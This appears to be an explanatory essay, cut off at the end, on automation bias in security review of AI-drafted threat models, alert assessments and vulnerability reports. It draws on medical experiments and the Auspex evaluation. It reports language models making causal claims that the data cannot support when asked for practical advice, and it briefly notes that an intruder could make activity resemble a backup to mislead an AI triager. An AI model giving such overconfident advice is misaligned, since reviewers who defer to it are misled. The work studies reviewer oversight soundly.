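# When security practitioners agree with AI-generated threat analyses: telling deference from sound judgement

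## What security reviewers are asked to approve, and what their agreement can mean

Threat analysis is the branch of computer security that deals with what could go wrong, or already has gone wrong, in a system. It produces written judgements, such as a list of attacks that a planned application might face or a note on whether last night's alarm was a break-in. Security staff used to write these themselves, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many of them, and specialists approve or correct the drafts. People who build or buy the drafting tools can cite the approvals as evidence that the drafts are good. An approval is evidence of this only to the extent that the reviewer tested the draft's claims, and it looks the same in a log whether or not the reviewer tested them.

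The question matters now because AI produces analyses faster than people can check them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, judge alerts and respond to attacks. The security chiefs among them spoke of billions of alerts a day and called automation essential. Vulnerability research has a similar problem, with a backlog of AI-found flaws that nobody has yet checked. When asked to rate five risks of language models, participants in almost every interview rated over-reliance highest. One SOC manager described how it would develop: the tool works, so people skip a review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. These answers show that participants worry about over-reliance when asked about it, but they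 don't measure how often it happens.

### The documents under review

A threat model is a list of possible attacks on a described system, usually with categories and countermeasures. Many threat models use STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for sorting threats into spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) gives an example entry for a team that updates its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. An attacker who has not logged in and has no special rights submits code to the team's repository, as the first step of a later attack such as switching off the logs. The entry includes the assumption that the attacker can reach the repository over the internet,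 and is categorised as both elevation of privilege and tampering.

The entry is well formed but bogus. Mbaka and Tuma wrote it to see whether people would catch it. GitHub lets owners set protection rules on a repository, and when the rules are on, the attacker cannot submit the code. A reviewer who does not know this and does not look it up will find nothing in the text to object to. According to the accompanying explanation, the verdict that the entry is bogus also depends on whether the owner has turned the rules on, which varies by repository.

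An alert assessment is shorter and more urgent. Monitoring software raises an alarm, and somebody has to decide whether it means an attack. A typical assessment might read: "Large encrypted transfer at 02:00. Pattern fits data theft. Escalate." A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept producing this sort of assessment for the company's own nightly backups. The model had no information about the backup schedule, and without it such transfers do look like theft.

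A vulnerability report describes a weakness in an existing program and rates its severity, from low to critical, by how much harm it could do and how easily. An invented but ordinary report might say, "A logged-in customer of the bank's website can read other customers' statements by changing the account number in the web address. Severity: high." The reviewer is asked to approve both the claim that the flaw exists and the severity rating. The reviewer can test the first by trying it. Whether "high" is the right rating depends on how many accounts are exposed and how hard it is for an attacker to become a logged-in customer, so a report can identify a real flaw and still rate it wrongly.

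Different people read these documents. Developers, software architects and security specialists do threat modelling. First-tier SOC analysts check alerts, rank them and throw out the false ones, often under time pressure. Vulnerability reports go to whoever maintains the program, or to a security team acting for them. Few of these readers know everything a draft covers. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had to make sense of a log from a wireless network controller he had never worked with, so he asked a language model to process the log and the manual. He found the result very helpful, but because he didn't know the controller, he was poorly placed to notice any errors.

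### Why ground truth is scarce

Judging whether an approval was deserved requires ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of both the AI output and the reviewer. Threat modelling offers very little of it. The predictions often concern software that nobody has built yet. Waiting to see whether a predicted attack happens does not settle the matter, because if it never comes, the threat may have been unrealistic, the countermeasure may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Completeness is even harder to establish. As Mbaka and Tuma note, no method of threat analysis can guarantee that a list is complete, and the field has no agreed point at which the work is finished. Practitioners go back over the same material to reassure themselves that they have not missed anything important.

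The usual substitute is a list written by an expert. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because experts disagree with each other, work at different levels of detail and sometimes miss threats. The researchers instead tested their threat-modelling tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, on two applications built with deliberate vulnerabilities for security training. AzureGoat has 7 known vulnerabilities and VulnBank has 63. The researchers gave the tool diagrams and descriptions of both systems but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert then found that the tool's threats covered all 7 in AzureGoat and, with the output of two runs merged, 58 of the 63 in VulnBank.

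This does check what the tool missed, but it hardly checks what the tool made up, because the study counted threats with no matching hole as valid if they fitted the framework. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. That is reasonable, since a design can have weaknesses that the trainers never planted, but it means that the score cannot go down when the tool adds a bad entry.

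Mbaka and Tuma prepared ten threats for each of two systems, five realistic and five bogus. Two researchers built the material and two more verified it. Every threat therefore has a correct answer, but the list is short and took a good deal of labour to prepare.

Where neither route is practical, evaluators rely on agreement instead. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system that generates attack trees (diagrams of the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal), reports scores from a panel of language models. A separate judge from another model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the graded judgements. The paper acknowledges that this comparison would miss blind spots common to both families, and it leaves the final check against ground truth to human experts at a later stage. Those experts would then approve or reject the AI's work. If they are swayed by the scores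 already in front of them, their check adds much less than it appears to.

Alerts and vulnerabilities are somewhat easier to check. An analyst can call the team that runs the backups, and a maintainer can try to reproduce the flaw. But the evidence on alerts is lopsided, because investigation reveals a false alarm, while an attack that an analyst dismissed may stay hidden for a long time.

### Automation bias, deference and appropriate reliance

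Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Deference is the act of accepting a particular suggestion because the machine made it, without a check that could have led to rejection. Reading the GitHub entry and finding it clear and well organised is not such a check, because the entry would have passed even if it were false. Reviewers can also defer without much faith in the machine. A tired analyst with four hundred alerts in the queue may defer to a tool he thinks is mediocre.

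A reviewer can make an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggestion, such as the bogus GitHub threat, or an error of omission by missing a problem, such as stolen passwords, because the draft has no entry for it. Bengio and colleagues report that research on older, non-AI automation in aviation and monitoring found both. AI-written security documents can also lead to both errors. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of language models on threat research, describes reports with thin or missing content on matters such as the attackers' identity and the root cause, and reports with wrong technical details, such as misidentified traces of an attack.

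Reviewers who agree with an AI may have already formed the same view rather than deferred to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accounts for this by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's, and its four reliance outcomes cover only cases where the two answers differ. A reviewer who writes down "attacker guesses a weak password" and then finds the same threat in the AI's list has agreed with the AI without relying on it. An ordinary approval log doesn't include reviewers' first answers, so it can't be used to distinguish this kind of agreement from deference.

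The aim of a review is appropriate reliance, which means accepting sound advice and rejecting unsound advice, rather than high or low agreement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Somebody who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well, but they call this compliance rather than appropriate reliance because the person has not told good advice from bad. Most of the evidence comes from laypeople, with novices used in 20 of the 22 experiments in their review. Security specialists may do better than novices, or may just be more confident.

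### Four cases and two reviewers

For any single item the AI is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their account of human review on the resulting four cases. In the terms of threat analysis they are these:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI item is sound | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection: a real threat drops off the list |
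| AI item is flawed | Error of commission: a bogus threat stays on the list | Correct rejection: the reviewer catches the flaw |

This table does not cover errors of omission. If the AI leaves out a threat, the reviewer has nothing to accept or reject, so a reviewer could judge every listed item correctly even though the list lacks the most important threat.

The acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that a reviewer approves or leaves unchanged. It is calculated from the total of the left-hand column, so it hides the difference between the rows. Suppose an AI writes 100 threats, of which 90 are sound and 10 are flawed. Reviewer A accepts everything. Reviewer B examines each threat and correctly judges 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones. B therefore accepts 81 sound threats and 1 flawed one.

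| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound threats accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Sound threats rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Flawed threats accepted | 10 | 1 |
| Flawed threats rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 82% |
| Correct verdicts | 90 | 90 |

The reviewer who did no work agrees with the AI more often than the other reviewer, but the two are equally accurate. When the AI is usually right, deference need not lower average accuracy and can even raise it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a person cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises as they accept more of it, provided the AI is right more than half the time. By one of their measures, B counts as under-relying on the AI, because B accepts 82% of the items while the AI gets 90% right.

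The two reviews are equally accurate but not equally useful. A returns the list unchanged, with all 10 flaws, which the organisation could have had without paying a reviewer. B returns 82 threats, only one of them flawed, but has also removed 9 real ones. If missing an attack does far more harm than spending an afternoon on a bogus threat, B's list may be the worse one to act on. The accuracy figure does not reflect this because it gives every mistake the same weight.

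A's approval doesn't show whether the list is good, because A would accept every threat whatever the AI had written. Suppose the AI does worse and only 60 of its 100 threats are sound. A still accepts all 100 and gets 60 verdicts right. B now accepts 58 (54 sound and 4 flawed) and still gets 90 verdicts right, so B's acceptance rate changes with the quality of the list.

The same mechanism can operate without made-up numbers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined a reading of the photographs with a reading of the specifications. The experimenters made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not its two readings agreed, so agreement between them was no sign that the AI was right. Showing people that the readings agreed still made them follow the AI more, and it did not help them spot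 its errors. Pricing used cars is very different from judging intrusion alerts, and the participants were not security staff. But a tool-maker who looked only at the acceptance rate would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

A middling acceptance rate doesn't prove sound judgement either. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is right on 7 items out of 10 and a person who accepts exactly 7. The person's final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which 7 they accept. Somebody who rejected 18 of the original 100 threats at random would match B's acceptance rate of 82%, catch about two of the ten flaws and get roughly 76 verdicts right.

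## How automation bias changes expert judgement

A reviewer can know enough to reject a wrong suggestion and still approve it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different mistakes. A security team that blames tired reviewers when the cause is an awkward correction form will fix the wrong thing. Most of the experiments on professionals come from medicine, where a specialist can often establish the correct reading of a scan or tissue sample independently of the AI and the person being tested.

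### What a suggestion does to a reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first value seen. Suppose an AI rates a vulnerability critical, and a reviewer who would have rated it medium on her own lowers it only to high. The AI has raised her rating by one grade even though she checked its rating and disagreed, so this isn't deference. With anchoring, answers should drift towards the AI's value whether that value is right or wrong. An approval log would not show the drift, because it would record her edit as a correction.

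Parasuraman and Manzey attribute over-reliance to how people divide limited attention, according to Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In this account, once a tool seems reliable, people turn to other work, and they skip verification most when they are busy. The account predicts errors of omission in particular, because nothing prompts people to check a case the machine has passed as normal. An eye-tracking study of mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, fits this prediction. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at those images less often and for less time.

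Effort may also discourage people from rejecting a draft. Accepting it takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer, typing it in and defending it. If effort matters, people should correct less when each correction takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong, and the others only had to mark it. The researchers scored seven tables, four of which contained wrong figures.

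Workers who had to type made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for workers' age, sex and other characteristics. The extra typing therefore made workers more likely to accept a figure without making them clearly better or worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect, although at 0.75 pounds it may have been too small to matter.

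In the same experiment, workers caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. No group worked without suggestions, so some of those misses were probably due to a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. Catching the bogus GitHub threat also takes specialist knowledge.

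Reviewers may also mistake fluent writing for competence. Okumura notes that language models add natural-language explanations to their advice, which makes it more credible, and that they sound equally confident on every subject. A human author writing outside their field often reveals it. If fluency misleads reviewers, they should be more likely to accept a wrong claim when it appears in a well-argued paragraph than when it appears as a bare label.

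Okumura's own experiment suggests that reviewers will often get the assured version. Four models from 2026 (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) were given statistics too weak to support a causal claim. When asked for academic scrutiny, each model refrained from making the claim in 91.7% to 100% of its answers. When asked for practical advice, each refrained in 6.7% to 18.3%. No human reviewers took part, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluency on automation bias plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

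People may check less when they feel that somebody or something else shares the responsibility. Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for a trial with physicians, lists this "diffusion of responsibility" among the suspected causes, but the trial did not isolate it. If this explanation is right, a reviewer who is personally accountable for the result should check more. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who has run one of the main experiments on automation bias, makes this point in a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society.

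Radiologists' comments in another experiment complicate the idea that accountability helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists about working with software that marks possible aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. Two said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for a marked finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about such findings, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement with the software. These radiologists felt entirely responsible, and that pushed them towards agreeing with it. Accountability should help only if the consequences of a mistake are as serious for a reviewer who agreed with the AI as for one who overruled it.

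As an AI tool improves, its remaining errors can become harder to catch, because reviewers get less practice with errors and have less reason to expect them. The evidence for this is indirect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they flag a cancer when AI sorting changes the share of cancers in their pile. If reviewers of drafts behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of flaws as flaws become rare. Suppose an AI improves from 100 flawed drafts in 1,000 to 10, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%. Six flawed drafts now get through instead of 20, so the organisation is safer, but the reviewer catches only 4 flawed drafts in every 1,000 instead of 80.

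Expectations may form more slowly than this account suggests. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven, perhaps because ten items were too few.

The last mechanism is that an AI draft can keep an expert from noticing what it omits. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes this in safety engineering, where analysts list the ways a machine could hurt someone. An AI's analysis of a care robot might organise the hazards around mechanical failure and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list will easily think of another kind of collision, but may never consider how a person with dementia would respond to the robot's warnings. Checking the list also tends to use up the time, because it gives quick, visible progress while the search for omissions has no clear end. Siddique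 adds that an engineer who finds a new hazard may drop it, assuming the AI would have listed it if it were real.

If this is right, a reviewer's additions should mostly resemble what is already on the list, and the remaining gaps should be where the AI is weakest. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification, but that figure, like the rest of the model, is theoretical, and nobody has measured it yet.

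### Anchoring and automation bias in the same experts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately in one group of professionals. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, were asked to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters to patients because a genetic test can wrongly come back negative if the sample has too few tumour cells. One common test requires at least 25%.

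Each participant first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection program that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted the cases in which an expert was on the correct side of the 25% line when working alone, but moved to the wrong side when assisted by an AI that was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%. In another 29, the expert changed a wrong answer to a right one with the AI's help.

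The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where no such error could occur. The rate must be higher among cases in which a correct expert faced a wrong AI. However, the experts never did a second round without help. Someone who says 23% one week may well say 27% two weeks later with no AI involved, so ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 38 errors.

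To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used the percentages themselves and estimated how much weight each source had in the final answer:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The experts thus gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own judgement. If a sample's true value is 20%, an expert who said 20% alone and then sees 40% from the AI will end up near 30%. That is above the 25% cutoff, so the case counts as automation bias. If the AI had shown 26%, the same expert would have ended up at about 23%. The expert would have given the AI the same weight, but the answer would have stayed below the cutoff and not been recorded as an error.

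Giving the AI's advice a lot of weight is not a fault in itself. The researchers point out that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally reasonable, and that people usually move only about 30%. The experts' average error also fell with help, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. They judged well if they gave good advice more weight than bad.

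Experts distinguished good AI advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The 0.74 somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because the experts' first estimates were relatively poor in these cases, and a second attempt without help would probably have come closer to the truth, and so to the AI's estimate. The 0.30 means that experts could partly resist bad advice but could not ignore it.

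Time pressure had different effects on the two measures.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The experts relied on the AI more when hurried, and their mistakes were larger. A count of overturned answers alone would show no harm from the time pressure. With only 19 cases in each group, the comparison of error sizes is only suggestive, but a separate test on all the assisted judgements also found greater reliance under the countdown.

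However, Rosbach and colleagues cite work in which people under time pressure relied on automation less. The evidence on workload is also mixed. Human-factors research mostly links automation bias to juggling several tasks, but the bias also appears when people have only one task, possibly because checking the output is laborious. An unhurried reviewer with no practical way to check a draft may therefore approve the same errors as a busy one.

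### Advice that experimenters made wrong on purpose

A tool's natural mistakes may fall on the cases that people also find hard. Experimenters can get round this by planting the errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had rated a set of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

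| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, and even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so each drop combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support pushed their accuracy well below the unaided level.

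Language models give advice as prose arguments rather than numbers, and doctors can choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, held in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

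Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both scores average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its own error rate has little bearing on the result because the researchers wrote the errors.

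Experts who change an answer after seeing the AI's are not always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings. When they changed a rating, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, as a second reader should. About as often, they said they had trusted the AI over their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists were also more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the cases where they felt surest. A reviewer's stated confidence in a draft is therefore poor evidence that he checked it.

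### Whether expertise protects

In the mammography experiment, experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Kim and colleagues found a larger difference between experience levels. Nine radiologists, three at each level, read 20 brain scans with and without the aneurysm software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on half the scans. Without the AI, the beginners rated the falsely flagged spot as certainly not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, but with it they did so in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

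The same beginners found every real aneurysm with the software's help, compared with 69% without it. They followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, and doing so helped the patients who had aneurysms.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology trainees on cancer cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held steady. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage group classified only 44% of the cancers correctly. A person who cannot do the task has little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion, and better warnings about AI would not change that.

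Other results are less clear. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in error between radiologists with more and less experience, though a pilot could easily miss one. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or roughly 0.18 between people with less than five years and people with more than fifteen. But this measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that more experienced people may be rejecting good advice as well as bad.

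Whether people care about the task seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work. This difference is a good reason not to apply Beck and colleagues' numbers directly to professionals, but it doesn't explain the mammography result, because those participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

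Beck and colleagues cite *Bending the automation bias curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), a study of national-security decisions, as evidence that knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, influences whether people trust a machine too much or too little, as does the difficulty of the task. Attitude also seems to matter. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer wrong figures through. The physicians in Pakistan had both medical degrees and AI training, but flawed advice still misled them. Since every participant took the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

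### Experts who discount good advice

Specialists also make the opposite mistake of trusting automation too little. Medical Economics, summarising a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that about three quarters of studies find "algorithm aversion", in which people override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, whose training may make them quick to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

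A trial with 50 American physicians may be an example of experts dismissing good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of them GPT-4 alongside their usual reference materials and the others only the reference materials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model could get better answers than their own, yet they gained almost nothing. It is unclear from the scores whether they read good advice and dismissed it or never asked the question that would have produced it.

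Experts in ordinary practice may keep working as before, even when they have an AI's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had none. The classifier did little better than chance. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's content, but the result would be the same if they had hardly used it.

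The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. Rosbach and colleagues report that their pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct, yet the same pathologists gave bad advice a weight of 0.30. If a security team responds to over-reliance by urging general suspicion of AI, its reviewers may reject more of the sound threats along with the flawed ones.

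### What may carry over to security work

Severity rating is the security task closest to these experiments. A reviewer who sees "critical" beside a vulnerability, much like a radiologist who sees a suggested BI-RADS category, is judging a single case with a grade already filled in. Anchoring very likely occurs in severity rating too, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

The medical evidence applies less directly to threat modelling. A radiologist searches an image that either contains a cancer or doesn't, whereas a threat modeller has to think of attacks that no document mentions. An AI's list of threats could narrow the modeller's search much more than a mark on a scan narrows a radiologist's, but the only basis for this claim is Siddique's theory.

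Expertise may protect security staff from automation bias less than it protects radiologists. A senior radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms, but a security specialist with fifteen years of experience may be assessing a product he has never seen before. The practitioner with the unfamiliar wireless controller was in that position.

Security staff have an advantage because they can sometimes test a claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If the same holds in security, deference should be weakest for vulnerabilities that a maintainer can reproduce in a few minutes, and strongest for threat models of software that nobody has built yet.

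The error rates in the experiments are another reason for caution in applying their results to security work. Experimenters need many errors to measure their effect in a short session, so the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms and 3 of 6 written cases. If a security tool errs once in 50 drafts, its reviewers have better grounds for trusting it than the radiologists had, but much less practice at noticing its errors. Security tools also face deliberate deception, which software that reads mammograms does not. An intruder who knows that an AI writes the first assessment of every alert has good reason to make his activity look like a nightly backup.

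## What evaluations of AI threat-modelling tools report as expert agreement

The medical experiments could separate sound judgement from deference because the right answer was known before the doctors gave theirs. Researchers who evaluate a threat-modelling tool seldom have an answer key, so some ask practitioners to rate the output, accept or decline it, or correct it. Each method produces a number that looks like a quality score, but how well it measures quality depends on what a reviewer would have had to do to lower it.

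### Auspex at JPMorgan Chase

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that JPMorgan Chase built for its own threat modellers. A user uploads a diagram of a system, and a language model turns it into a written description. The model then uses further prompts, based on how the bank's specialists work, to turn the description into a list of threats. It labels each threat with one or more STRIDE categories and with the security properties the threat endangers: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data) or availability (the system keeps running). The process takes minutes, while threat modelling by hand takes weeks or months.

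The evaluation of Auspex, published in March 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model. The researchers chose eight real banking systems of average size and complexity, partly based on which experts volunteered. Auspex produced 28 to 35 threats per system, 246 in all. One expert reviewed the list for each system, a member of the bank's staff who had already modelled that system by hand. The experts rated the tool as a whole, judged whether each threat was real, and corrected the labels.

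The experts in the study could compare the draft with an earlier analysis of their own. Most users of a tool like Auspex won't have one, because they use it to avoid weeks of manual work. The experts were therefore probably better than most users at spotting a bad entry.

The researchers made little use of the manual models because, they explain, the bank's experts work too differently for the models to serve as an answer key. They also did not ask the experts whether Auspex had missed any threats the experts had found by hand, so the evaluation does not measure omissions.

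### Hamming loss and optional corrections

For the labels, the researchers showed each expert the categories that Auspex had chosen and asked for corrections, which could mean adding a category or removing one. They then compared the tool's labels with the corrected ones using Hamming loss. This is the share of yes-or-no label decisions on which two sets of labels differ:

Hamming loss = number of differing label decisions ÷ (number of threats × number of possible labels)

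STRIDE has six possible labels, so labelling two threats takes twelve yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the tool labels a login with a stolen password as spoofing, and the expert adds elevation of privilege, which makes one difference. The tool also labels a flood of traffic that takes down a website as tampering, and the expert changes this to denial of service. Removing one label and adding another makes two more differences. The loss is the share of decisions that differ, which is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. If the expert had changed nothing, the loss would have been 0.

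Seven of the eight experts changed none of the labels, so the loss for their systems was 0 on both STRIDE and the three security properties. The eighth expert's changes gave a loss of 0.23 on STRIDE and 0.03 on the security properties. Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts felt no need to modify the labels.

The corrected labels also serve as an approximate "gold standard" (a set of right answers), which makes the comparison circular. The gold standard is the tool's own labels with any changes the expert chose to make. If the expert makes none, the calculation compares the tool's labels with themselves.

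| Auspex's label | What the expert does | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Checks it and agrees | None |
| Right | Never reads it | None |
| Wrong | Never reads it | None |
| Wrong | Notices but leaves it | None |
| Wrong | Corrects it | Loss rises |

Hamming loss is a perfectly good measure when the right labels come from somewhere else. Here it measures how much the experts edited.

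### Four explanations for the unchanged labels

The labels may simply have been right. Even a language model from 2024 could easily sort a described attack into six categories.

The task may also be so easy that a good score means little. If the threat is an attacker flooding a server with requests, anyone who knows the six categories will call it denial of service. On tasks this easy, another tool or a novice would have done as well as Auspex.

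An expert may also leave a label unchanged without thinking it is the best one. STRIDE categories overlap, and Mbaka and Tuma labelled their bogus GitHub threat as both tampering and elevation of privilege. An expert who would have chosen both may see only "tampering" and accept it as good enough. Changing the label also takes effort, and the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment made fewer corrections when each one took more work.

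The last possibility is that the experts hardly looked. Each had about thirty threats to review, with two questions and two sets of labels per threat. Doing nothing counted as an answer for the labels but not for the questions.

These explanations would predict different results if the experts had labelled the threats on a blank form, or had reviewed a set that included a deliberately absurd label.

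| Explanation | Labels on a blank form | An absurd label |
|---|---|---|
| Good labels | Match Auspex's | Experts correct it |
| Easy task | Match Auspex's, even when novices do the labelling | Experts correct it |
| Default left alone | Often differ from Auspex's | Experts correct it |
| Little effort | Could match or differ | It stays |

The researchers tried neither. Having people work separately first is laborious but possible. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two specialists independently draw each graph of how an attack on a self-driving vehicle's sensors could spread, then compare their versions.

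The STRIDE loss for the one expert who made changes was 0.23, or about 1.4 changes per threat if the researchers used the usual formula (the paper does not print one). That is a thorough revision, but the same expert changed the security properties only about once in every eleven threats, so they did not edit everything heavily. Either Auspex labelled this system far worse than the other seven, or this expert was much more critical of the STRIDE labels than the other seven experts. With only one expert per system, there is no way to tell which.

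Seven experts changed none of the labels on more than 200 threats, which is also surprising. If a careful expert would want to change something on one threat in 20, and the threats are independent, the chance of no changes would be about 1 in 50,000. Even at one threat in 100, the chance would be only about 1 in 8.

So if the experts did check carefully, they must have agreed with GPT-4-Turbo almost perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that the bank's experts do not follow a common practice. Experts may write up a threat differently and still agree on its category, but near-perfect agreement would be unusual for categories that overlap this much. Good labels probably explain many of the zeros, but not all of them.

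### The threats that experts rejected

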